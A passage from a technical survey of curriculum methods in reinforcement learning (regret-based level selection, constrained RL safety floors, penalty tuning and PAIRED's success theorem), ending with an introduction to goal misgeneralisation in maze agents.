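In Sokoban, MNA did no better than MaxMC when used with PLR, and much worse when used with ACCEL. After seeing these results, the researchers guessed that favoring hard levels helps less in Sokoban because most random levels are impossible and many of the rest are already hard. On this evidence, MNA is a better score for some kinds of level, and nobody has found a score that works best for every kind.

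DEGen's benefit depends on both of its parts. Students trained by a learned teacher that used MNA but built each maze in advance solved 34% of the ordinary test mazes and 8% of those with a key. DEGen with either of the older scores did no better than training on random levels. With MNA, it beat the replay methods in both kinds of maze, but its lead over the best of them was small until the training grids reached 21 × 21. At 17 × 17, students trained with DEGen solved 78% of the key mazes, compared with 77% for PLR with MNA. At 21 × 21, the figures were 80% for DEGen, 43% for PLR with MNA, and 31% for ACCEL. These comparisons use equal numbers of student updates, but a DEGen run took about 26 hours, compared with 7 for PLR.

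#### Adding the errors of a world model

*TRACED* tries to fix positive value loss by adding something to it. The regret of an action depends partly on where the action leads, and a student can be wrong about that too. TRACED trains a second network to predict the next observation and adds that network's average error to the score:

estimated regret = positive value loss + α · prediction error.

TRACED then adds a second term, co-learnability. After the student trains on a level, TRACED measures how much the estimated regret fell on the levels it replays next and credits the drop to the earlier level. The credit is imprecise because the student trains on several levels at once and they all share it. The rest of the method is the same as ACCEL.

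Over ten runs on 12 test mazes, TRACED's students solved 66% of attempts after 10,000 updates, and ACCEL's solved 54%. Robust PLR reached 65% after 20,000 updates. On six kinds of walker terrain, TRACED's average return was 90 and ACCEL's was 50, over five runs. TRACED's additional network added only about 6% to ACCEL's training time in the mazes.

It is less clear which term helps more. In one ablation, with five runs per version, the maze average was 0.65 without co-learnability and 0.40 without the prediction error. In another, the researchers set each term's weight to zero, which should give the same two versions, but the average was 0.50 without co-learnability and 0.60 without the prediction error. Because the order reversed, the difference between the terms may be mostly noise. The full method scored highest both times, at 0.70.

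### Regret that no student can remove

MNA and TRACED are both attempts to measure regret more accurately. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes problems that can arise even when regret is measured perfectly.

Take two T-shaped mazes. In one the goal is at the end of the left arm, in the other at the end of the right arm, and the student can't see which until it has chosen. Reaching the goal pays 1 and choosing the wrong arm pays −1. The teacher can also use ordinary mazes, which pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Three students would have these regrets:

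| Student | T-maze, goal left | T-maze, goal right | Ordinary mazes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left, solves ordinary mazes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Guesses, fails ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Guesses, solves ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For each T-maze, some policy gets 1, so a wrong turn counts as regret. But no single policy gets 1 on both, because the mazes look the same until it is too late to choose correctly. A student minimizes its worst-case regret by guessing evenly, which still leaves a regret of 1 on each maze. Beukman and colleagues call this irreducible regret. Dennis and colleagues' guarantee that a minimax regret policy solves every solvable level doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a single policy can solve them all.

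A regret teacher gets stuck on these two levels. If the student favors the left, its regret is higher when the goal is on the right, so the teacher shows that maze more often until the student shifts back toward the right. Eventually the student guesses evenly and the teacher shows each T-maze half the time. The regret is then 1 on both T-mazes, while regret on an ordinary maze can't exceed 0.9, so the teacher shows only T-mazes. The student can't improve on those, so learning stops. Minimax regret also ranks the second and third students in the table equally, because their largest regrets are the same.

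Regret filters out sealed mazes, but it doesn't filter out levels where success depends on something the student has no way of knowing.

The newer scores don't filter out the T-mazes either. A student that guesses evenly solves each T-maze half the time, so the learnability is 0.25, the maximum. If the student expects a return of 0 and gets −1, MNA counts a missed opportunity worth 1. TRACED's prediction error stays above zero because no network can predict which arm holds the goal. Its co-learnability term might help a little, since practising on T-mazes makes no other level easier, but it is only one part of the score.

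### Refining minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues' solution is to keep the minimax regret policy where it matters and improve it everywhere else. Suppose the teacher and student reach an equilibrium in which the teacher uses only the two T-mazes. The refinement freezes the student's behaviour for every history of observations and actions that can occur in those mazes. The game then restarts without the T-mazes, and the student may change its behaviour only for histories that never occur in them. When this game reaches an equilibrium, the refinement freezes that behaviour too, and so on until the teacher has used every level.

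The student behaves the same way on the T-mazes, so its regret there can't change. Its worst regret on the remaining levels can't rise, because it can always keep its old policy. The final policy therefore still has the smallest possible worst-case regret, and it has improved on other levels wherever the frozen behaviour allowed. Beukman and colleagues call this a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy.

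Because the earlier behaviour is frozen, if an ordinary maze begins with the same view as a T-maze, the student has to act as it would in the T-maze, even if another action would suit the ordinary maze better. The refined policy is the best only among policies that keep to the earlier behaviour.

Their algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), is a practical approximation:

1. Train with Robust PLR for a fixed number of steps and assume that it has roughly reached equilibrium.
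2. Start a new buffer and reject any level that the student can't distinguish from those in earlier buffers.
3. Train on the new buffer, but update the policy only on the parts of an episode that couldn't have happened in an earlier buffer's levels.
4. Repeat a few times, for example four.

ReMiDi keeps a single network, so updates for new levels can still disturb the older behaviour slightly. It also has to determine whether a given history could have occurred in earlier levels. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their simple environments, but they acknowledge that doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

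#### What ReMiDi achieved

Beukman and colleagues scored levels by exact regret, so poor estimates can't explain the results. When T-mazes were available, Robust PLR trained its students on almost nothing else, and they did badly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi's students trained on T-mazes at first, then moved on to other levels and solved more of the test mazes. In another experiment, the teacher could blank out everything the student saw. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on these blanked-out levels. Its students still solved many test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's, so stalled training doesn't always produce poor students.

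The clearest case is a game with 64 levers. The right lever gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −1, and the teacher decides whether the student can see which is right. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are ten times larger. A random guess then scores about −9.7 on average when 10 was possible, a regret of 19.7 that no student can reduce. When the answer is visible, the regret is never more than 2. Robust PLR therefore trained almost entirely on games with hidden answers. In those games, students trained with Robust PLR and ReMiDi both found the right lever about once in 64 tries, which is the best any student can do. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's students always chose the right lever, while Robust PLR's students failed.

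The researchers also trained four simulated robots to walk. The teacher could interfere with the robot's movements or demand a specific action that the robot had no way to know, with a large reward or penalty. The table gives average returns on undisturbed walking over ten runs. In the middle column, the buffer ranked levels by the student's lowest return, as a minimax adversary would.

| Robot | Robust PLR | Lowest return | ReMiDi |
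|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed all these tests to contain irreducible regret, and they say it hasn't been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, where one policy can usually do well on every level. Poor estimates of regret also seem to have protected students from stalling, because a teacher that can't measure regret well doesn't settle on the levels where it is highest. If so, stalling will become more common as scores like MNA improve and as researchers use more varied environments.

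### When the student loses the ability to learn

Training can also stall because of the student's own network. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (November 2026), Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues looked for this in Kinetix, a simulator that generates physics puzzles from shapes, joints and thrusters. They trained students for 2 billion steps on small, medium and large puzzles, with five runs each.

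On the large puzzles, PLR kept returning to levels with high positive value loss but low learnability, which the students rarely solved. This looks like the stalling that Beukman and colleagues describe, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim to have found irreducible regret. The evidence about PLR's priorities is also indirect, because the paper's settings list MaxMC, not positive value loss, as PLR's score.

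They found signs that the networks themselves were deteriorating. The weights kept growing throughout training. On large puzzles, the value estimates separated good situations from bad ones less well, and the network's internal representations of different situations became more alike. A student network in this state may fail to improve on a level that a fresh network could learn from.

To test this, they kept the curriculum rule the same and changed how the student learns. After each update, they clipped the value network's weights to a fixed range. They also had the network predict probabilities for 51 ranges of return instead of a single value, which limits the effect of any one large error. Together, these changes raised solve rates and returns with PLR, SFL, ACCEL and random levels. On the large puzzles, clipping alone did about as well as the combination.

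SFL and random sampling don't use the value estimate to choose levels, so their improvement must come from students learning better rather than from better difficulty scores. PLR uses the value estimate both to update the student and to rank levels, so the repair may have helped in two ways, which the experiments can't separate. The gain with random levels also shows that the problem isn't limited to adaptive curricula.

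The repair mattered more in longer runs. When the researchers extended PLR's training on small puzzles from 2 to 5 billion steps, the ordinary students' returns fell and the stabilised students' returns kept rising. The repair also changed the curriculum, although PLR's rule was the same. The average learnability of the levels stayed about the same on small puzzles, rose on medium ones and fell late in training on large ones, even as the students on the large puzzles improved.

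## What a fixed safety floor requires

The difficulty tests in the earlier sections work mainly from the student's rewards, and none of them measures harm. If stepping on lava doesn't change the reward, a student that crosses it can get the same score as one that avoids it. Engineers who care about the difference need a second signal, called cost, which counts harm or rule-breaking during an episode, and a limit, D, on how much cost they will accept.

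### The constrained decision problem

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements. It keeps reward and cost separate. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the problem to many levels. If J(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ and C(π, θ) is its expected total cost there, the problem is to

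maximise the average of J(π, θ), subject to the average of C(π, θ) ≤ D.

Both averages are taken over the target distribution, the levels where the finished agent will work. In the lava maze, suppose the cost is 1 the first time the student steps on lava in an episode and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the average cost is the share of episodes in which the student steps on lava, so a limit of one episode in a hundred means D = 0.01.

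D works like a minimal criterion for the student. A policy with an average cost of 0.02 fails, however high its return. Among policies that pass, only the return matters, so a cost of 0.009 with a return of 0.8 beats a cost of zero with a return of 0.7.

Somebody still has to define the cost function, and any harm they leave out goes uncounted. Ray and colleagues accept that constraints don't remove this problem, but reply that engineers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with reward functions, and that a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. That seems right, but a floor still protects only against the harms in its cost function.

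### Limits that sound alike

The same D can express different requirements. Suppose each step on lava costs 1. Student X steps on lava once in every episode. Student Y avoids it in 99 episodes out of 100 and stands in it for 100 steps in the other. Both have an average cost of 1 per episode.

| Requirement | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 1 per episode | pass | pass |
| Lava in at most 5% of episodes | fail | pass |
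| Cost of at most 1 in every episode | pass | fail |

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven such forms, including limits that apply at every time step, like a speed limit that changes along a road. Some forms imply others. For example, the chance of touching lava at all can't exceed the expected number of steps on it, so keeping the expected number at or below 0.05 also meets the 5% requirement. But this limit is stricter than necessary, because it would rule out Y, which touches lava in only 1% of episodes.

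#### On average or on every level

A student can meet a limit on average cost while exceeding it on some levels. If it has no cost on nine mazes and a cost of 0.8 on the tenth, its average is 0.08, which meets a limit of 0.1 even though the tenth maze does not. In *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) define the problem with a stricter limit, which must hold from every starting state. But when they test finished policies, they average the cost over 128 episodes and call a policy safe if that average is below 25. Limits on the average are the most common form, probably in part because an average is much easier to measure.

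#### During training or only afterwards

If all training happens in a simulator, a fall hurts nobody, and the engineers may need only the finished agent to meet the limit, but a robot learning beside people has to meet it from the start. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the final policy's safety cost separately from the average safety cost over all of training.

Even a limit during training can mean two things. Suppose D is 1 and the expected cost alternates between 0 and 2 for 1,000 episodes. If the excess in one episode can cancel the slack in the next, the total violation is zero. If only the excesses count, it is 500. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes these two totals. Koprulu and colleagues use the second, which they call constraint violation regret:

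Σ over episodes of max(average cost − D, 0).

This regret is unrelated to the regret that PAIRED estimates. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that all earlier guarantees for a common family of algorithms, which adjust a penalty on cost as they learn, allowed cancellation. Such a guarantee covers the final policy but doesn't ensure safety during learning. They proved the first guarantee for this family that doesn't allow cancellation.

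#### On the student or on the levels

Engineers can also limit what the teacher may build. Wang and colleagues capped POET's stumps at a height of 5, its gaps at a width of 10 and its roughness at 10, whatever the agents could do. These caps don't limit how often a walker falls, because a bad walker falls even on flat ground. Banning lava would prevent any contact with it during training, but the student would never practise avoiding it, so it would be untested if lava appeared where it was deployed.

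### Why a difficulty test can't limit cost

POET compares an agent's score with a band, PAIRED compares the student's return with another agent's, and PLR and ACCEL compare a level's score with the scores of other levels. Each method measures the student using only its rewards and its predictions of them, so two students that match on both get the same result on every level. If those students can still differ in safety cost, the result can't show which of them is safe.

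In the lava maze, two students can have the same difficulty scores but different safety costs if lava leaves the reward unchanged and doesn't end the episode. Suppose there are two routes of 20 steps, one dry and one with four lava tiles. With the usual reward formula and a limit of 250 steps, both routes give a return of 0.928. A student that always takes the dry route and one that always takes the lava route both have a success rate of 1, a learnability of zero and the same regret. If both predict their returns correctly, their value errors are also zero. Counting one per lava tile, their safety costs are 0 and 4.

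The comparison can also penalize the safer student. Suppose the dry route takes 60 steps, which gives a return of 0.784. A PAIRED antagonist that cuts through the lava still gets 0.928, so the safer student has an estimated regret of 0.144. This estimate is accurate because regret is defined over all policies, including those that walk on lava. PAIRED's teacher would then be rewarded for building more mazes where avoiding lava takes longer.

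These cases are constructed, but experiments also show that high reward does not ensure low cost. Ray and colleagues included ordinary reinforcement learning in their tests to check whether doing well at a task would automatically make an agent safe, and found that it did not. In many of their environments, the quickest way to a goal ran through the hazards.

The argument fails when the reward already accounts for safety violations. In ACCEL's lava grid, touching lava ended the episode with no reward, so a student that succeeds in 99% of attempts can touch lava in at most 1% of them. That success rate would guarantee the floor, but a difficulty test selects levels the student hasn't mastered. Learnability is highest when the student succeeds half the time, and on such a level it may touch lava in up to half of its attempts. A curriculum that trains the student until it succeeds on every level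 could eventually protect the floor, and minimising worst-case regret does this under some conditions.

### Charging harm as a penalty

If rewards leave out harm, engineers could simply subtract it. They would choose a penalty λ and train the student on

reward − λ · cost.

Every difficulty test would then take harm into account without needing a separate limit.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) make the best case for this in *Safe Value Functions*. They consider systems with no randomness, a fixed set of failure states and starting points from which the agent can avoid failure forever. They prove that some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe without making it worse at the task, and that any larger penalty works too. In the maze, for example, no return can exceed 1, so a student can never gain by stepping on lava if the penalty per lava tile is above 1.

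The result applies when the limit is zero and the student has finished learning. Massiani and colleagues add that engineers often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and that a very large penalty can discourage exploration. Ray and colleagues likewise write that the student learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

A curriculum makes the penalty harder to choose because the reward gained by causing harm varies between levels. Suppose a shortcut across one lava tile takes 20 steps and the dry route takes 60. The shortcut earns 0.144 more, so any penalty above 0.144 makes the student go round. On a harder level where the dry route takes 200 steps, the shortcut earns 0.648 more. A penalty of 0.3 therefore deters the student on the first level but not on the second. As the teacher moves to harder levels, a student with an unchanged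 penalty may start crossing lava. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes the same effect with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, where high enough pay makes reckless driving worthwhile.

#### Limits above zero

A fixed penalty also does not reliably produce the best policy under a limit such as D = 0.1. On the first level, that policy takes the shortcut in 10% of episodes. But a student with a penalty below 0.144 always takes the shortcut, and one with a higher penalty never does. At exactly 0.144 the two routes are equally good, so the student has no reason to take the shortcut 10% of the time instead of 90%.

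*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of rooms 1 and 2, and as much of the rest as possible in room 0. From room 0 it must move to one of the others, and from either of those it can stay or return. Suppose a designer sets a reward of 1 per step in room 0 and chooses the rewards for the other two. If room 1 has a higher reward than room 2, the best policy never visits room 2. If both have the same reward and it is less than 1, the robot spends half its time in room 0, which leaves too little for the others. If both rewards are more than 1, it can stay in one of those rooms forever. If all three rewards are 1, every policy is equally good, including those that break the time requirements.

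With neural networks, the right answer may not even be among the tied solutions. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x no greater than, say, 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, but no value of λ gives that answer if we minimise cos x + λ sin x instead. As λ passes 1, the result jumps from π/2, which breaks the limit, to 0, which is needlessly strict.

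Ramirez and colleagues also tried 20 penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, on a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. The 14 smallest penalties gave averages of at most 54%, and the six largest gave at least 75%. A method that raises the penalty when the average is below 70% and lowers it when the average is above 70% reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes. At the target, the classifier's accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues admit that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. But testing each penalty takes a full training run, and in a curriculum the right value may have changed by the time the search ends.

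#### Adding the penalty to the teacher's test

Even with the penalty, a difficulty test receives only one number, so it can't separate return from cost. With a penalty weight λ of 1, a student with a return of 10 and a cost of 3 has the same combined score as one with a return of 7 and no cost. Koprulu and colleagues included a teacher of this kind in their comparison. It required return minus cost to stay above a threshold, so a high enough return could make up for any amount of harm.

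Penalties are reasonable when harm can be traded against performance, as Ramirez and colleagues accept. For example, a delivery company might tolerate a few more scratched parcels in exchange for faster rounds. When the limit is fixed, engineers have to state it and check it separately, even if they also use a penalty to train the student to meet it.

### How a curriculum can move the average cost

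Checking the limit separately isn't enough if the teacher chooses the levels for the check. Suppose a student has stopped changing and trains on two levels. Its expected cost is 3 on level A and 0 on level B, and D is 1. If a share q of training is on A, the average cost is 3q.

| Share of training on A | Average cost | Limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | appears to hold |
| 90% | 2.7 | broken |

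If the teacher rates A as more useful for learning, it might raise A's share of training from 30% to 90%. The average cost then triples, even though the student's behavior hasn't changed. The student's cost on A was already 3 when the floor appeared to hold, but the student was training on A less often.

In the other direction, the teacher cuts A's share from 90% to 30%, and the average cost falls from 2.7 to 0.9. The student has learned nothing, but the training curve looks as if it had learned to be careful. This can happen unintentionally. PLR, for example, replays A less often once the student's return there becomes predictable, even if the student collects that return by walking through lava.

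Constraint violation regret has the same weakness when used to measure the student. Over 100 episodes, it totals 170 at the 90% share and zero at the 30% share. Koprulu and colleagues define it on the curriculum's own levels and note that a teacher can lower it by choosing levels where the current policy has a low cost. This reduces accidents during training, which matters if training can hurt someone, but it gives no evidence that the student would be safer on A.

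The shift can also cause a method that adjusts the penalty during training to move it in the wrong direction. At the 30% share, the average cost of 0.9 is below the limit, so the method lowers the penalty even though the student's cost on A is three times the limit. If the teacher later returns to A, the lower penalty gives the student less incentive to act safely than before.

The engineers therefore have to measure the student against the floor on a distribution that the curriculum cannot change. If the target distribution is half A and half B, the student's average cost is 1.5, so it fails. If the floor applies to every level, the student fails because of A alone. In both cases, the verdict on a given policy stays the same when the teacher changes the training levels or another agent improves. The floor is absolute in this sense, although a failing student can still pass by changing its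 behaviour.

Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. A curriculum makes this more likely because it deliberately trains on a different mix of levels from the target. A separate test on episodes drawn from the target distribution avoids the problem. To be 95% confident that a student touches lava in fewer than 1% of episodes, engineers need about 300 test episodes in a row in which it never does, all with the same frozen policy. They have to test again after any further training.

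A fixed distribution can still be the wrong one. If the engineers choose target levels with hardly any lava, a reckless student will pass. Requiring the student to meet the limit on every level avoids the need to choose a mix, but nobody can test every possible maze, and some may have no safe route to the goal.

### Walkers that freeze before obstacles

A floor on its own is easy to meet, because an agent that does nothing rarely breaks anything. The walkers that Wang and colleagues trained directly on five of POET's courses showed this kind of caution, stopping at obstacles to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling. Their best scores were:

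| Course | Best score |
|---|---|
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |
| Steep stairs | 24.0 |
| Rugged hills | 39.6 |

One walker lowered a foot to the bottom of a wide gap and kept its balance there until time ran out. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* suggests that agents trained with the methods ACCEL was compared against may have done something similar on the walker's terrain, where many courses were useless for learning. This would explain their low scores, but the experiments didn't measure the behaviour.

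All five scores are below 50, the lower end of POET's admission band, so POET would reject these courses as too hard for such walkers. A floor on falls gives the opposite impression. Suppose each fall costs 1, D is 0.1, and three walkers with invented scores try the same course:

| Walker | Score | POET's verdict on the course | Floor on falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 20 | too hard | pass |
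| Always falls halfway | 120 | suitable | fail |
| Always gets across | 310 | too easy | pass |

On this course, POET would train only the walker that breaks the safety floor. That is sensible in a simulator, where falling halfway suggests that practice may help. The transfer rule is more troubling because extra distance can offset the 100-point penalty for falling. A walker that earns 145 points for distance and then falls scores 45, so it would replace one that stops safely with 39.6.

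The frozen walkers were rightly counted as failures on these five courses. POET's own agents crossed the courses with scores of at least 230, so crossing safely was possible, and the frozen walkers lacked the skill. They met the floor but didn't solve the constrained problem, which is to find the policy with the highest return among those that meet it. They had also stopped improving, so more training on the same course was unlikely to help.

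If a gap is too wide for any walker, stopping in front of it is the best a walker can do. Its low score looks the same as that of a walker that fails to cross a passable gap, so the score can't distinguish the two cases unless a second agent, like PAIRED's antagonist, gets across.

The answer can also differ between training and use. A real robot that reaches a gap it can't yet jump should stop. Its regret is high because a better policy could get it across, but trying to jump would probably end in a fall. During training, stopping at the gap is a reason to give the robot easier gaps to practise on. Koprulu and colleagues describe a similar choice in a maze where a teacher that ignores cost places goals among the hazards. The student either walks through the hazards and incurs a high cost, or stays out and fails the task.

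Standing still can also be dangerous. A robot that freezes on a railway crossing is in danger, but a cost function that counts only falls wouldn't count that danger. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, judges agents by a hidden performance score that covers both the task and safety. Doing nothing is safe in all the environments, yet an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. That ranking may suit a researcher comparing algorithms, but a fixed floor would pass the idle agent and fail the unsafe one.

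## When minimising worst-case regret also protects a floor

A curriculum can protect a safety floor without measuring cost if the reward already treats breaking the floor as failure. Theorem 1 of the PAIRED paper, by Dennis and colleagues, shows when this works. The theorem is about succeeding or failing at a task, but its proof also holds if "failure" means an episode in which the agent breaks the floor.

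### PAIRED's success theorem

The theorem has three premises:

1. Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success is higher than every failure.
2. The gap between the two classes, S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread of returns within either class.
3. Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

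If all three hold, any minimax regret policy also succeeds on every level where success is possible.

The reliable policy from premise 3 has a regret below the gap, C = S_min − F_max, on every level. Where success is possible, it gets at least S_min and no policy gets more than S_max, so its regret is at most S_max − S_min, which is less than C. Where every policy fails, its regret is at most F_max − F_min, also less than C. A minimax regret policy's largest regret is no higher than the reliable policy's, so it is also less than C. But a policy that fails on a level where another succeeds has a regret of at least C there, so a minimax regret policy never does this.

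The last step needs only a largest regret below C, so training doesn't have to find the exact minimum.

### Building the floor into the reward

Premise 1 suits a rule about single episodes, such as never touching lava. A limit on average cost is a looser floor because it allows some episodes in which the agent touches lava, each of which would be a failure under the theorem.

Even the reward in the mazes where Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED doesn't meet premise 2. The reward is between 0.1 and nearly 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so rewards for success are spread over 0.9, while the gap between failure and the lowest success is only 0.1. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these mazes. A smaller speed bonus would fix this. If the reward for reaching the goal were 1 − 0.4·(M/T), it would be at least 0.6, with a spread of 0.4 and a gap of 0.6. *Improving Regret Approximation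 for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* later uses the theorem to justify training on regret, provided the reward meets these conditions.

If the task return runs from 0 to 1 and engineers subtract a single penalty P from any episode that breaks the floor, safe episodes score between 0 and 1 and unsafe ones between −P and 1 − P. Each range has a spread of 1, and the gap between them, P − 1, has to be larger than that, so P has to be more than 2. A penalty just above 1 was enough in the lava maze, but it is not enough here because the student may not know which level it is on.

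Premise 3 is often easier to meet for a floor than for a task. In the two T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues, the student can't see which arm holds the goal. If we put lava at the end of the wrong arm, no policy reaches the goal in both mazes, but standing still is safe in both. Suppose the reward is 1 for the goal, 0 for standing still and −2 for lava. Guessing has an average return of −0.5, so its regret is 1.5 in each maze. Standing still has a regret of 1, so the student stands still. If the reward for lava were only −0.5, guessing would have a regret of 0.75 and the student would guess, touching lava half the time.

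### When caution costs too much

A narrow gap causes trouble whenever two levels look alike and only one is dangerous. Suppose a robot has to reach the far side of a frozen pond. The ice is thick on one level and thin on the other, and the robot can't tell which until it is on the ice. A cautious policy walks round the pond, and a reckless one goes straight across. Falling through the ice violates the floor, though the robot climbs out and still earns 0.3.

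| Way round | Policy | Return, thick ice | Return, thin ice | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Cautious | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Short | Reckless | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Long | Cautious | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Long | Reckless | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The cautious policy has the smaller worst-case regret when the way round is short, but the reckless policy does when it is long. Falling through is equally harmful in both cases. A longer way round reduces the reward for caution, so on thin ice the reckless robot loses only 0.1 compared with the best alternative.

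If the cautious policy earns c, its largest regret is 1 − c and the reckless policy's is c − 0.3. Minimising worst-case regret therefore selects the cautious policy only if 1 − c is less than c − 0.3, which requires c to be above 0.65. This condition restates premise 2, since 1 − c is the spread of the successes and c − 0.3 is the gap. A maximin rule would select the cautious policy in both cases, because even 0.4 is better than 0.3.

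Regret behaves this way because it measures the distance from the best possible result, and a floor is a line that stays where it is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this objection to regret in general: a policy can fall short of the best and still do good, so a shortfall alone doesn't reveal whether anyone was harmed. They measure from a baseline value V₀ instead, the return if nobody deploys the agent at all. Anything below V₀ is harmful. To grade the harm, they use a second value V₁, the return from a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η if

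V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V₁).

In the grid-world example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V₁ is 0, so a return of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree one half. Finding a better policy changes regret but not these two reference values.

*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about controllers that have to learn how a system behaves while steering it. A controller's regret can grow as slowly as you like while its worst-case peak has no limit, and the controller with the lowest possible worst-case peak can score badly on regret. The result doesn't carry over directly to regret on a level, because the paper defines regret as total cost over time minus that of a benchmark with perfect knowledge.

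### Breaking the floor two times in seven

Even when the way round is short, the robot can lower its worst-case regret by randomising. If it crosses the ice with probability q, its regret is 0.2(1 − q) on thick ice and 0.5q on thin ice. The worst case is smallest at q = 2/7, where both are 0.143. This is below the cautious policy's 0.2, so the minimax regret policy falls through about 29% of the time when the ice is thin.

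*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that with two options, and real uncertainty about which is better, minimax regret always randomises if it can. If the options' largest regrets are A and B, the mixture reduces the worst-case regret to AB/(A + B), which for the pond is 0.2 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.143. This can be sensible for a planner choosing between two medical treatments. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* argues that splitting the patients makes both kinds of mistake but makes each of them smaller. Randomising in this way does not help protect a floor on falling through ice.

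The mixture violates premise 1 of Theorem 1, which requires *all* achievable returns to be either successes or failures, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. Taken by themselves, the cautious and reckless policies satisfy all three premises, since the successes are spread over 0.2, the gap is 0.5 and the cautious policy always succeeds. But on thin ice the mixture's expected return is 5/7 × 0.8 + 2/7 × 0.3 = 0.657, which lies between the failure at 0.3 and the lowest success at 0.8. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that a policy which doesn't succeed on a level has failed there completely and lost at least C, whereas the mixture loses only 0.143.

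So Theorem 1 effectively covers only policies that always succeed or always fail on a given level. Dennis and colleagues don't discuss mixtures in that proof, though they do restrict another theorem in the appendix to deterministic policies. The restriction is a poor fit for PAIRED, whose students are neural networks that output probabilities, and the pond game has no equilibrium without randomising. If the student always walks round, the teacher shows it thick ice, where it could gain by crossing. Once the student always crosses, the teacher switches to thin ice and the student goes back to walking round. In the only equilibrium, the student crosses two times in seven and the teacher shows thick ice five times in seven. This equilibrium makes the PAIRED student's policy a minimax regret policy, but Theorem 1 doesn't cover that policy because it is a mixture.

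A weaker guarantee survives. On a level with no randomness of its own, a policy that fails with probability q when it could have succeeded loses at least qC. If its largest regret is R, then

q ≤ R/C.

For the pond this gives 0.143/0.5, or 2/7, so the bound can't be improved. A stricter floor, such as a 1% chance of falling through, would require engineers to penalise the fall until the reckless policy's return on thin ice was −19, compared with 1 for a clean crossing. No finite penalty would reduce the chance to zero.

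### Levels where no policy is safe

Theorem 1 guarantees success only on levels where success is possible. If every route on a level falls below the floor, even the best possible return is a failure, and a student's regret is only the difference between its return and that of the mildest failure. If all failures give the same return, regret is zero and a regret-maximising teacher has no incentive to build the level.

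Regret excludes unavoidable harm, which is sensible for training because the student can't learn to avoid it, but that harm still counts against the floor. Suppose 5% of the levels in the target distribution have no safe route and the floor allows harm in 1% of episodes. A student with zero regret on every level can still cause harm in 5% of episodes, five times the limit. Further training won't fix this. The engineers have to keep the agent away from those levels or give it a safe option, such as refusing to start, and reward refusal enough that it counts as a success.

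Teachers also have to guess which levels are unsolvable. The MNA score from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* is zero on any level the student has never solved. If the same rule were applied to a floor, it would discard a pond the student has always fallen into, even if there is a path around it. PAIRED has the same problem when its antagonist also falls in every time.

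Ignoring unsolvable levels is still much better than seeking them out, as a maximin teacher does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of teacher in mazes where walls sometimes cut a mouse off from its cheese. Teachers that ranked levels by regret quickly dropped such mazes from their buffers. When teachers ranked levels by the student's lowest return instead, about 80% of the buffer was unsolvable for most training mixes, compared with at most about 18% of newly generated levels. The students of these teachers did badly even on ordinary mazes.

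### Rare levels that expose the wrong goal

That study was mainly designed to test whether regret can correct a failure that rarely shows up in training. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner. In a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, it still walks competently to the corner and ignores the cheese. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a proxy, a goal that happened to match the real one during training.

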